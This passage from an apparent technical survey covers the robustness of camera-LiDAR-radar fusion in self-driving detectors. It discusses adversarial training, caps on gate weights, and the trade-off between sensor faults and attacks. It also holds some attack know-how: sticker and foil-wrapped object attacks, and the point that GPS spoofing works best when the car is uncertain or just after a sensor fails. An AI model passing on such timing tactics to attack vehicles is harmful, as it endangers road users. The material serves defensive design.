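| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Every kind of training lowered the clean score, but training on attacks against both sensors within the car boxes lowered it least. On the Waymo data, this was also almost always the most robust form of joint training, even against attacks on the whole input. Wang and colleagues think training on whole-input attacks makes a detector too cautious. For example, one of their models drew a box around a car that was so large it gave little information about the car's location.

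Even after adversarial training on both sensors, the late-fusion detector was still less robust to image attacks than it had been before any adversarial training. When the LiDAR attack covered only the cars, all the jointly trained detectors did worse than the originals. Joint training has another use, however, because some attackers can reach several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which a single object misleads a car's camera, LiDAR and radar.

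### Measuring which stream is vulnerable

The most fragile sensor varies by model. The camera was the most fragile in the camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested, but in AVOD the LiDAR was even more vulnerable than the camera. Wang and colleagues think this is because AVOD uses a bird's-eye view of the LiDAR points, which preserves small changes that a depth map partly smooths out.

VARMAT, the method from *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, measures a stream's vulnerability as the size of its features times the size of its gradient. The product comes from an approximation of how much a small attack on the features would raise the loss:

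ΔL ≈ λ · Σₘ wₘ · ‖gₘ‖ · ‖xₘ‖

Here xₘ is the feature vector of stream m, gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to xₘ, λ is the attack's overall strength, and wₘ is the share of the attack applied to that stream. The length of the feature vector matters because the paper limits each attack to a fraction of that length. Suppose the video features have length 10 and a gradient of length 0.3, giving a product of 3, while the audio features have length 20 and a gradient of length 0.05, giving a product of 1. A given share of the attack then does three times as much damage to the video stream as to the audio stream.

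The obvious defense is to add the sum of these products to the training loss. But the model can then reduce the loss simply by shrinking its features, which also shrinks the attacks that the test allows. A version trained this way scored 75.8% under PGD on the features. When the researchers attacked the model's inputs instead, accuracy fell to 7.2%, and with another training method it was only 2.8%. VARMAT therefore penalises only the gradients:

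penalty = β · Σₘ ‖gₘ‖

The penalty is a sum over all streams and doesn't directly measure the imbalance between them. According to the paper, the penalty should still reduce the imbalance because the most vulnerable streams contribute most to the sum.

The researchers added the penalty to four existing methods of fast adversarial training, which use single-step attacks to save time. The improvements that the paper reports are the largest gains on each dataset across all the methods and attacks. In those cases, the scores without and with the penalty were:

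| Dataset and task | Clean, without → with | Attacked, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, sentiment | 78.8% → 79.2% | 55.8% → 68.5% |
| UR-FUNNY, humor | 62.5% → 63.9% | 35.8% → 58.0% |
| AVMNIST, images and audio | 67.7% → 62.2% | 1.6% → 12.7% |

On the first two datasets, which combine video, audio and text, the extra robustness did not reduce clean accuracy. On AVMNIST, clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points and the model still failed on most attacked inputs.

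The paper also tested training that concentrates on the weakest stream but, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, protecting all the streams together worked better. On CMU-MOSEI, with the simplest of the four methods, attacking only the video stream during training gave 51.9% under PGD, while attacking all the streams equally gave 55.8%. Applying the penalty only to whichever stream was currently most vulnerable gave 62.6%, while applying it to every stream gave 68.5%.

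In the main tests, VARMAT's attacks alter the encoded features, so they measure how well the rest of the model handles a limited change in those features. A fragile encoder could turn a small change in the raw data into a feature change far beyond that limit. VARMAT therefore works best with robust encoders rather than in place of them.

### What to train, and in what order

The best evidence for training the encoders first comes from chatbots that answer questions about images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training failed when the model's image encoder was fragile. The model's average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, both were zero. When the model started with a robust encoder, the same kind of training raised its caption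 score under the strongest attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and its accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

In *Towards Robust Training of Multi-Sensor Data Fusion Network against Adversarial Examples*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2021) train a sensor fusion network in the same order. It first learns robust features from each sensor separately, then learns to combine them. They report that it resists attacks better than fusion networks trained in other ways.

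Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, also begin with the separate parts. They trained one classifier on clean images and eight on attacked images, then trained all nine together with a softmax gate. On CIFAR-10, the combined model scored 91.2% on clean images and 64.2% under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 88.0% and 58.1% for a single network trained on PGD attacks. But the robustness figures are probably too high, because an undefended network scored 37% under their PGD attack, while Chen and colleagues' undefended network scored 0% at the same attack size. The method also needs a lot of compute, with about 240 GPU-hours of training and nine networks to run for every image.

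It makes sense to train a gated sensor model's encoders first, each on attacks against its own stream, and then train the gate and fusion layers on attacks against every stream. If the designer later adjusts the encoders, the gate needs further training after each adjustment, as in AdvMoE, so that it is always updated last. Attacks used in training should be no larger than a real attacker could manage. On Waymo, training on whole-image attacks lowered the clean score of Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector by almost half, while training on LiDAR attacks confined to the cars lowered it by only about 6%.

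If there is only enough compute to train one part, the choice depends on how much the sensors overlap. With three or more sensors that usually detect the same objects, it should be the gate, because excluding the attacked sensor loses little information. With two sensors, or with sensors that each supply something the others can't, it should be the encoders.

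## What does a bound cost when a sensor simply breaks?

A cap applies even when nobody is attacking. When a camera fails, the gate should move all of the camera's weight to the other sensors, and a cap on their weights can prevent this. How much this hurts performance depends on the number of sensors, how unequal they are, and whether the gate would have moved all the weight without the cap.

### With two sensors, a cap only moves the error

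Suppose two sensors estimate the distance to a pedestrian. One is right and the other is off by D meters, so the fused estimate is off by D times the bad sensor's weight. If the two weights add up to 1 and neither can exceed c, the bad sensor's weight can range from 1 − c to c.

If the sensor has merely broken and the gate notices, the gate gives it the lowest permitted weight, and the error is (1 − c)D. If an attacker controls the sensor and can steer the gate, the sensor gets the highest permitted weight, and the error is c·D. For D = 10 meters:

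| Cap | Error if the sensor breaks | Error if somebody attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 10 m |
| 0.9 | 1 m | 9 m |
| 0.7 | 3 m | 7 m |
| 0.5 | 5 m | 5 m |

The two errors always add up to D, so a tighter cap reduces the error under attack but increases the error from a broken sensor by the same amount. At a cap of 0.5, both weights are fixed and the gate has no effect.

In practice, D will differ between an attack and a fault, because an attacker picks the false reading that does the most damage and a fault's error isn't chosen at all. Clipping the values a sensor can report limits D in both cases, which no choice of cap can do.

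The calculation also assumes that the gate detects the fault. If an uncapped gate would still have given the broken sensor a weight of 0.4, a cap of 0.6 makes no difference, because it permits the same weights.

### Excluding a broken sensor takes four streams

With more streams, the healthy ones can share the broken one's weight. If one of k streams fails, the other k − 1 can hold at most (k − 1)c between them, so the gate can exclude the broken stream entirely only if

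c ≥ 1/(k − 1)

With k streams and a cap of c on each one's weight, a broken stream keeps at least 1 − (k − 1)c of the total weight, so excluding it requires c ≥ 1/(k − 1). Keeping an attacker below half the weight requires c < 1/2. With three streams, no cap meets both conditions, because excluding a broken stream requires a cap of at least 1/2. With four streams, any cap from 1/3 up to just under 1/2 meets both.

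| Streams | Lowest cap that allows exclusion | Weight left on a broken stream at a cap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the pedestrian example, a dead camera outputs 0 while the LiDAR and radar put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9 and 0.8. An uncapped gate gives a fused probability of 0.87. Capping each weight at 0.4 leaves the camera with 0.2 of the weight and lowers the fused probability to 0.68, but the car still brakes. If fog lowers both working sensors to 0.6, the uncapped gate gives 0.60 and the capped gate gives 0.48. With the capped gate, the car then fails to brake even though both working sensors favor a pedestrian and nobody has attacked the system. A fourth sensor that also reported 0.6 would let the capped gate give the camera no weight, which would bring the fused probability back to 0.60.

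A second camera with the same view as the first doesn't count as a fourth sensor, because an attacker could alter both at once.

With only three streams, the dead camera's share can go to a dummy stream that favors no class. This raises the capped result in fog from 0.48 to 0.58, and the car brakes. The method works for a missing signal or a black image because a simple check can detect either one, but dirt on a lens is harder to identify.

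Excluding two broken streams out of k requires a cap of at least 1/(k − 2), so keeping an attacker below half the weight as well requires at least five streams. A simultaneous breakdown and attack is harder to handle, because the attacker can steer the gate into giving the broken stream weight again. With four streams and a cap of 0.4, the attacked and broken streams could each get 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the other two combined. Even if the broken stream favors no class, those two can't outweigh the attacked one. The unaffected streams can outweigh it only if the cap c satisfies 1 − 2c > c, which means c < 1/3. With a cap that low, excluding the broken stream when there is no attack requires at least five streams.

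A floor is worse for this purpose because it leaves some weight on the dead sensor however many streams there are. With four streams, a floor must be above 1/6 to keep every stream below half the weight. The dead sensor then keeps more than a sixth of the weight, while a direct cap of 0.4 lets the gate reduce that weight to zero. Mixing the gate's output with equal weights imposes a floor, so it is a poor way to impose a cap when there are four or more streams.

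### The cost on an ordinary day

A cap can also reduce accuracy when every sensor works. Suppose two sensors make independent errors that average out to zero, with variances of 1 and 9. The variance of the fused estimate is

w₁² · 1 + w₂² · 9

This is lowest when each weight is proportional to one over the sensor's variance, which here means weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Cap | Best permitted weights | Variance of the fused estimate |
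|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |

The better sensor alone has a variance of 1, so with either cap, or any other cap below 0.8, the car would get a more accurate estimate by ignoring the second sensor. If the sensors were equally accurate, the best weights would be 0.5 each and a cap would not make the estimate any less accurate.

Adding streams reduces the accuracy lost to the cap but doesn't eliminate the loss. With four sensors of variances 1, 9, 9 and 9, the best weights give a variance of 0.75, and capping each weight at 0.4 raises it to 1.24. The fourth stream lets the gate drop a broken sensor, but the gate still can't rely mainly on one that is much better than the rest.

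*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting rule in a car detector. Its network predicts a variance for each sensor at every location on a map of the car's surroundings, then divides the sensor's gate value by that variance. With equal gate values and predicted variances of 1 and 9, the sensors get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so a cap of 0.7 would override the weights that are best according to the network's predictions.

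Fusion can also do worse than a single good sensor in real systems. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes this in 3D panoptic segmentation, which assigns each part of a scene to a class and an object, when one sensor has failed or lost its calibration. Its proposed method estimates how reliable each sensor is and gives unreliable image features less weight. Under sensor failures, it loses 1.2 points, while an existing method loses about 5.

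### Early gates moved in the wrong direction

A cap does no harm if the gate never needs the weights that the cap forbids. Shim and colleagues provide some of the oldest evidence on how gates use the range of weights available to them. They built ARGate in 2019 to correct the unstable weights of NetGated, the early camera-LiDAR gate.

ARGate adds a small auxiliary network for each sensor during training. Each one tries to solve the whole task from its own sensor alone, so its error shows how useful that sensor is for the current example. The training loss is

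L = L_main + α · Σₖ wₖLₖ + β · Σₖ (wₖ − tₖ)²

Here wₖ is the gate's weight for sensor k, Lₖ is the auxiliary network's error and tₖ is a target for the weight. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two extra terms. The middle term multiplies each auxiliary error by the sensor's weight, so a dead sensor's huge error doesn't dominate training. The target falls as the error rises, so the last term pushes the gate to give a failing sensor little weight. The designer removes the auxiliary networks after training.

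The paper tests two ways of setting the target. ARGate+ uses a fixed exponential formula. ARGate-L learns the relationship with a small network whose structure ensures that a larger error never raises the sensor's own target.

The main test used nine motion signals from a smartphone's accelerometer and gyroscope to identify six activities, such as walking and sitting. In the hardest version, random noise replaced eight of the nine signals in two thirds of the examples. Shim and colleagues compared the weights the two models gave one acceleration signal. When that signal was noise, NetGated's weights still had a peak near 0.4, while ARGate+ kept its weights between about 0.06 and 0.10. When it was the only clean signal, NetGated often gave it a low weight, while ARGate+ mostly gave it between 0.33 and 0.45.

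| Model | All signals clean | One clean signal of nine |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 94.06% | 62.06% |
| NetGated | 94.50% | 62.90% |
| ARGate+ | 95.69% | 67.09% |
| ARGate-L | 96.71% | 69.63% |

About two thirds of ARGate+'s lead over NetGated comes from the auxiliary networks sharing their early layers with the main model, rather than from the weight targets. A version with the sharing but no weight targets scored 65.69%.

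ARGate+ improved on NetGated by moving its weights a short way in the right direction. Even when only one signal was clean, it left more than half of the total weight on the eight noisy ones, and a cap of 0.45 would hardly have affected it. A wider range might still have helped, because ARGate+ passes its targets through functions that compress them, which may be why the range was narrow.

In a second test, the models identified ten drivers from 15 engine and vehicle readings. With ten of the readings replaced by uniform noise, NetGated scored 62.21%, the model without a gate 65.36% and ARGate-L 73.85%. A gate that often gives the wrong sensor too much weight can be worse than no gate, and capping such a gate might even help when sensors fail.

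### Confidence can't identify the broken stream

A gate also needs a signal showing which stream has failed. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* compares several such signals on tasks with two streams and two possible answers. One task is to predict whether a Reddit post about the climate will be popular, from its text and from tabular data about its author and community. Another is to judge sentiment in the CMU-MOSI film reviews, and a third is to classify reactions to posts on a Kyiv news channel. To imitate an outage, the researchers shifted and rescaled one stream's data and added noise. The table shows the error rates, and its last column is for the best stream used alone.

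| Task and failed stream | Plain average | Confidence weighting | Competence weighting | Best single stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, text | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Reddit, tabular data | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.240 | 0.234 |
| CMU-MOSI, language | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Kyiv channel, text | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.345 |
| Reddit, none | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.234 |

Confidence weighting matches plain averaging in every row. The paper explains this by saying that a failed stream stays confident. That may be true, but the tie isn't evidence for it, because with two streams and two classes both methods must choose the same class. Suppose one stream gives the first class a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.3. The average is 0.55, which favors the first class. The stream at 0.8 is also more confident, since the other is only 70% sure of its answer. Giving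 it more weight raises the result to 0.57, which still favors the first class. When two streams disagree, the plain average already follows the more confident one, whether or not it has failed, so a useful gate needs information other than confidence.

Competence weighting gets this flexibility by checking how far each stream's data has drifted from normal. It trains a classifier to tell incoming data from reference data, and the more easily the classifier can separate the two, the less weight the stream gets. This requires a batch of inputs, so the method suits a lasting outage better than a fault in a single frame. It came close to the best single stream in three of the four outages. It failed on the Kyiv channel, where the paper describes the remaining stream as weak and drifting. With no outage, it raised the Reddit error from 0.227 to 0.254.

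A cap on each stream's weight could undo some of the benefit of shifting weight away from a failed stream. Suppose the failed stream gives the right answer a score of 0.05 and the healthy one gives it 0.65. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the combined score is 0.59, and the model chooses correctly. A cap of 0.7 forces the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the score to 0.47, and the model chooses wrongly.

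### What car detectors lose when a sensor drops out

Most recent measurements of sensor loss come from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a LiDAR. Researchers remove a sensor's data and measure the mean average precision (mAP) of 3D object detection. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, which introduced the three-decoder detector MoME in 2025, tested a wide range of existing models this way. Four of them show the pattern:

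| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras | LiDAR covers only the front 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 22.4 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 |

Six of the fusion detectors in the comparison scored between 66.9 and 71.0 with both sensors, but only between 0.0 and 0.2 without LiDAR, although all six cameras still worked. A good score on clean data is therefore almost useless for predicting how well a detector will work when a sensor is lost.

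CMT achieves most of the recovery in the table without a router. It has a single decoder, but its developers trained it with one sensor randomly missing, and it reaches 38.3 without LiDAR. MoME's three decoders and router add another 4.2 points.

Training on missing sensors isn't always enough, however. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tried it on BEVFusion, a widely used detector that merges camera and LiDAR data into a bird's-eye view. The score without LiDAR rose only from 0.0 to 12.1, and the score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Their own system, Grace-BEV, first trains a camera route that doesn't use LiDAR, then trains the gates with most of the network frozen, and finally adjusts everything together. It raised the score without LiDAR to 32.8 and the score with both sensors to 68.3. Three detectors that had scored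 0.0 without LiDAR scored between 32.8 and 34.7 with Grace-BEV. Training the whole system at once, instead of in stages, gave only 4.8.

Training also has to include the sensor failures the model will face. When Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV with the cameras sometimes missing but the LiDAR always present, it scored 5.2 without LiDAR.

Grace-BEV's score of 32.8 during a LiDAR outage is close to the 32.6 scored by a separate detector that used only the cameras. Grace-BEV therefore recovers about as much as the cameras can provide, and a better gate could add little. The harm a cap does during the outage should be measured as the drop below 32.8 rather than 68.3, since even perfect weights couldn't reach 68.3 without LiDAR.

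Another approach is to reconstruct the missing data. *ModalPatch* (2026) describes an add-on that predicts a missing sensor's features from earlier frames and uses uncertainty estimates when fusing them. The add-on improved mAP by 11.14% on average when sensors were missing 30% of the time. In the two-sensor formula, reconstruction reduces D rather than the broken sensor's weight, so it could also help under a tight cap. But the predictions become less reliable as an outage continues, because the scene changes.

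### How much a cap would take back

MoME's router shows when a gate uses its full freedom. The figures are the shares of possible objects that it sent to each decoder:

| Condition | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No LiDAR | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LiDAR covers only the front 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |
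| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router switches almost completely when a sensor is gone, but hardly changes in fog or at night. The router's behavior may understate how much the model adapts to weather, because the decoder that uses both sensors can still shift its attention between them.

Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) report a similar pattern in *SARFusion*, a later detector of the same kind. It sends most objects to the camera branch when LiDAR fails and to the LiDAR branch when the cameras fail, but keeps many in the fused branch in bad weather. Switching between branches adds very little while both sensors work. On clean data, a single fused branch scored 70.7, and adding the other branches with a router raised this to 70.8. An estimate of overall driving conditions brought it to 71.1.

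The switch also has to happen object by object. When LiDAR covers only the front of the car, objects behind the car have no LiDAR data, while those ahead still have good data from both sensors. MoME's router uses only the sensor data near each object. Letting it attend to the whole scene instead lowered the score with front-only LiDAR from 50.6 to 25.7, but barely changed the score with no LiDAR. A gate that sets one weight for the whole scene couldn't treat the two groups of objects differently, even without a cap.

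None of these studies tested a cap, but Grace-BEV includes a similar test. One of its gates mixes two versions of the camera features, one that uses LiDAR to judge depth and one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues replaced this gate with a fixed half-and-half mix, which is what a cap of 0.5 would force on two weights. The average score over five kinds of sensor failure fell from 48.9 to 35.5.

This probably overstates how much a bound lowers the score, because they changed the mix after training and the rest of the network did not adapt to the change. One of the five results is also hard to explain. With LiDAR missing, the learned weight averaged about 0.49, and the gate's input should be the same in every frame because it comes only from the LiDAR. The gate should then behave almost exactly like the fixed mix, yet the gate scored 32.8 and the fixed mix scored 24.1. The result without cameras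 doesn't have this problem, and there the fixed mix lowered the score from 63.6 to 51.6.

A second comparison avoids the late change. Grace-BEV has another gate, which scales the camera and LiDAR features at each location just before the detector uses them. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that simply adds the two sets of features, with everything else the same:

| Final fusion step | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
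|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 66.8 | 27.1 | 57.2 |
| Learned gate | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Removing the gate's freedom here lowers performance by 1.5 points on clean data and by about 6 when a sensor is missing. A cap may lower it by more, since in this test the first gate could still adapt and the encoders could learn to scale their features up or down, which has much the same effect as changing the weights. A cap looser than 0.5 should lower performance less in either comparison.

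The gate shifts weight the most during a total outage, which is also the easiest failure to detect without a gate. A separate check could remove a sensor that sends no data and let the gate divide the weight among the rest. For a car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, this would avoid the cap's drawback during the outage. But it would leave two sensors, and no cap can hold both below half the weight. An attacker could exploit this by blinding one sensor and altering another.

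## How tight should the bound be?

With two sensors, a tighter cap gives more protection against attacks but makes it harder to recover from faults, so the designer has to decide how to weigh the two cases. One way is to minimise the error in the worse case, regardless of how likely each case is. Another is to estimate how often sensors fail and how often somebody attacks them, then minimise the average error.

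### The smallest worst-case loss

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, work out the first approach for a linear model with two sources. Each source carries some private information, and both carry the same shared information. For a camera and a LiDAR, the private parts might be color and exact depth, and the shared part might be whether there is an object at all. The quantity to predict is

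y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

where z₁ and z₂ are the private parts, z₃ is the shared part, and each β is the strength of its part. The model has to read z₁ from the first source and z₂ from the second, but it can read z₃ from either. If it takes a share a of z₃ from source 1 and 1 − a from source 2, it predicts clean data perfectly whatever the value of a.

The split matters when one source is noisy. If independent noise of variance σ² affects both parts of that source, the expected squared error is

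- σ²(β₁² + a²β₃²) when source 1 is noisy
- σ²(β₂² + (1 − a)²β₃²) when source 2 is noisy

Kim and Ghosh minimise the larger of the two. Unless one private part is much stronger than the other, the best split makes the two errors equal:

a = ½ · (1 + (β₂² − β₁²)/β₃²)

Suppose the squared strengths are 1 for source 1's private part, 2 for source 2's private part and 4 for the shared part. The best split then gives source 1 a weight of 0.625 on the shared part and source 2 a weight of 0.375, and the error is 2.5625σ² whichever source is noisy. An even split gives an error of 2σ² when source 1 is noisy but 3σ² when source 2 is. Noise in source 2 causes more error through the private part, so the model should read more of the shared part from source 1. If source 2's private part had a squared strength of 5 or more, the model should read the shared part from source 1 alone.

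Training with noise on both sources at once gives the even split instead. That split has a slightly lower error when both sources are noisy, 5σ² compared with 5.125σ².

In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh replace the noise with an attack that can change each component by at most ε. The damage then depends on the strengths instead of their squares. With the same strengths as above (1, 1.41 and 2 before squaring), the best split reads about 0.60 of the shared part from source 1 and 0.40 from source 2. They also show that training on attacks against both sources at once can do equally well if neither private part dominates. But in this example the combined damage is the same for every split, so that training doesn't favor the best one. It could equally produce a model that reads the shared part entirely from source 2, which would raise the worst damage from 2.21ε to 3.41ε.

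The split in this model is fixed. If a gate could vary it and an attacker could steer the gate, the designer would need to cap each source's share, and the two caps would have to add up to at least 1. The worst case is mildest when the caps are 0.625 and 0.375, which prevents the gate from changing the split at all. A fault that the gate handles correctly is never the worst case, so with two sources, minimizing the worst case does not reward the gate's ability to recover from a fault.

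### A test on a car detector

In a deep network, the designer can't easily tell which features are shared, so Kim and Ghosh turn the rule into a training method. It alternates between clean and noisy batches. On a noisy batch, it adds noise to each source in turn and updates the model using only the largest of the resulting losses.

They tested this on AVOD, the two-stage camera-LiDAR detector, in a version that averages the two sets of features. The noise had a standard deviation of 191 for image values, which run from 0 to 255, and 0.15 meters for the LiDAR coordinates. The table shows average precision on KITTI cars:

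| Training | Clean, easy | Clean, moderate | Worst source noisy, easy | Worst source noisy, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.41 | 72.74 | 47.41 | 41.84 |
| Noise on both sources | 75.96 | 66.68 | 61.53 | 52.72 |
| Noise on the worst source | 76.28 | 67.10 | 71.65 | 62.14 |

On easy cars, the worst-source score rose from 47.41 to 71.65, and the gap between the scores for the two noisy sources shrank from 26.7 points to 3.7. The clean score on moderate cars fell from 72.74 to 67.10. It fell just as far when the model was trained with noise on both sources, so the loss probably comes from training on noise in general. Clean scores for easy and hard cars barely changed.

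This 2019 test used random noise on a detector without a gate, so it provides little evidence about attacks. Results for Kim and Ghosh's own fusion layer suggest that robustness to noise may not carry over to attacks. Their latent ensemble layer, which learns which feature channels to mix, raised the worst-source score on easy cars to 61.97 without any noisy training. But the latent ensembling layer that Yang and colleagues trained on attacks failed almost completely on KITTI cars when the camera was attacked.

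*Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) trains a gate for the worst case by hiding streams in the patterns that leave the gate most uncertain. It also derives a bound for the worst subset of available streams. This prepares the gate for missing streams but not for falsified ones.

### Weighing failures against attacks

For the second approach, suppose that a sensor breaks with probability p_fail and that somebody attacks it with probability p_attack. As before, the bad sensor is off by D. The fused estimate is then off by (1 − c)D after a fault that the gate notices and by cD under an attack, so the expected squared error is

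p_fail · (1 − c)²D² + p_attack · c²D²

This is smallest at

c = p_fail / (p_fail + p_attack)

With two sensors, the cap can't go below 1/2, so that is the best cap if attacks are at least as likely as faults.

With rates of 0.01 for faults and 0.001 for attacks, the best cap is 0.91. For D = 10 meters, a fault then causes an error of 0.9 meters and an attack causes one of 9.1 meters. This cap gives little protection against attacks, and it lowers the expected squared error only from 0.100 without a cap to 0.091.

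The formula assumes D is the same in both cases, but an attacker can choose a large D. If an attack puts the sensor off by 30 meters and a fault by 10, the best cap falls from 0.91 to 0.53.

More sensors make the choice easier. With k sensors, only one of them bad, the best cap is

c = (k − 1)p_fail / ((k − 1)²p_fail + p_attack)

or 1/k if that is higher. For a fault rate of 0.01, this gives:

| Sensors | Best cap, attack rate 0.001 | Best cap, attack rate 0.01 |
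|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

If the designer underestimates the attack rate by a factor of ten, the cap is badly wrong with two sensors but only slightly wrong with four.

These figures exclude the accuracy lost to a cap when there are no faults or attacks. In the earlier example with error variances of 1 and 9, tightening the cap from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.4 to the squared error of every ordinary frame, about four times the total that faults and attacks contribute here. Minimizing average squared error therefore tends to favor loose caps. In that average, a hundred errors of 1 meter count the same as one error of 10 meters, although the single large error is far more likely to kill someone.

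### Why the attack rate isn't fixed

A designer can at least estimate the failure rate from records. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) trains a model that uses several sensors to aim a radio beam, and removes one randomly chosen sensor from a training example with probability p_f, an assumed failure rate. For cars, even this rate is uncertain, because public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

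The attack rate is harder to estimate because attackers respond to the design. Suppose an attacker needs to shift the estimate by more than 6 meters to cause a crash. A cap of 0.91 allows a shift of 9.1 meters, so attacks can succeed and may become more common. If their rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.83. A cap of 0.6 would limit the shift to 6 meters, making the attack pointless, and the expected squared error from faults alone would be 0.16. The formula doesn't give this cap because it treats the attack rate as independent of c. A designer who sees few attacks after tightening the cap might also wrongly conclude that a looser one is safe.

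Attackers can also choose when to attack. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, simulated false GPS signals against the system that Baidu's Apollo self-driving software uses to locate the car. In one recorded drive, 71% of even the strongest attacks they could compute moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimeters, but a few moved it by more than 2 meters, all when the system was relatively unsure of its position. Their practical attack first looks for such a period, then quickly increases the false offset. An average over all moments understates this risk. For a car with a gated model, a good moment to attack would be just after another sensor has failed.

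### A split that nobody planned

Training divides influence among the sensors even if the designer sets no cap. The October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues shows that this division can be uneven. Of their five camera-radar models, RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate depth.

They altered the camera images in eight ways: Gaussian, median and bilateral blur, four kinds of motion blur (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational), and distortion from an extra lens. They altered the radar data in three ways, by making the distances wrong, adding false points or removing real ones. The table shows how much average precision or average depth error changed at the strongest setting of three of these:

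| Model | Measure | Camera: vertical motion blur | Radar: distances wrong by 200% | Radar: 70% of points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | precision | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | precision | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | error | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | error | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | error | +333% | +17% | +2% |

Each change is relative to the clean score from the same set of tests, because the camera and radar tests have different clean scores. In a second set of camera results for RC-PDA, the error rose by 116%. Even the mildest vertical blur cut RADIANT's precision by 20%.

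Attacks on the radar have little effect here because the radar has little influence on the result. According to Zhou and colleagues, object detectors of this kind commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. In effect, this puts a very tight bound on the radar's influence and no bound on the camera's. It removes many false radar points, but probably also prevents the radar from revealing a pedestrian the camera has missed.

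All these alterations were preset, so the radar's robustness may be overstated. An attacker who searched for the most harmful radar points might do more damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest a gate that sets the weights from each sensor's estimated uncertainty and from how far the two sensors disagree, but they did not test it. The gate they sketch uses an uncapped softmax over the two sensors, so an attacker who fooled the uncertainty estimates could still give a compromised sensor nearly all the weight.

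### Tighter caps for sensors that are easier to attack

The camera-radar models limit the radar most, although cameras appear to be easier to attack. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that attacks made without inside knowledge of the model mostly targeted cameras. Many of these attacks need only a sticker or another object in the scene. Attacks on LiDAR and radar more often assumed full knowledge of the model and used special equipment to interfere with the signal.

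A designer could respond by capping the camera's weight at 0.3 and the LiDAR's and radar's at 0.45 each. If the two sensors not under attack have equal margins, those margins then have to exceed 0.43 to withstand an attack on the camera, compared with 0.67 under a cap of 0.4 for every sensor. But they have to exceed 0.82 to withstand an attack on the LiDAR or radar. The caps also change the minimum weight a broken sensor keeps, which is 0.1 for the camera and 0.25 for the LiDAR, compared with 0.2 for either one under equal caps of 0.4.

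The ranking may reflect which sensors researchers have studied most. Only 7 of the 48 studies cover attacks on radar alone, compared with 17 for cameras and 17 for LiDAR. Khan and colleagues describe radar attacks as largely underexplored, and at least one avoided costly equipment by using objects wrapped in metal foil. Attackers may also switch to the LiDAR once the camera has less influence. Giving a fragile encoder less weight is easier to justify, because the designer can measure each encoder's sensitivity.

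Limits can also depend on a running estimate of trust. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) combines reports from several agents that track the same objects. It multiplies each report's weight by the agent's estimated trust, a number between 0 and 1, raised to a chosen power. At a trust of 0.5 and a power of 2, the report keeps a quarter of its usual weight. The method is meant partly for attacks that gradually shift an object's position. But it estimates trust from sensor data, so an attacker who sends believable data for long enough may stay trusted.

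### Limits on how fast weights can change

Another option is to let the weights move over a wide range, but only slowly. Suppose the gate runs ten times a second and no weight can change by more than 0.02 each time. In the pedestrian example, the attacker would then need 2.3 seconds to raise the camera's weight from 0.4 to 0.85. This would defeat an attack that lasts only a few frames.

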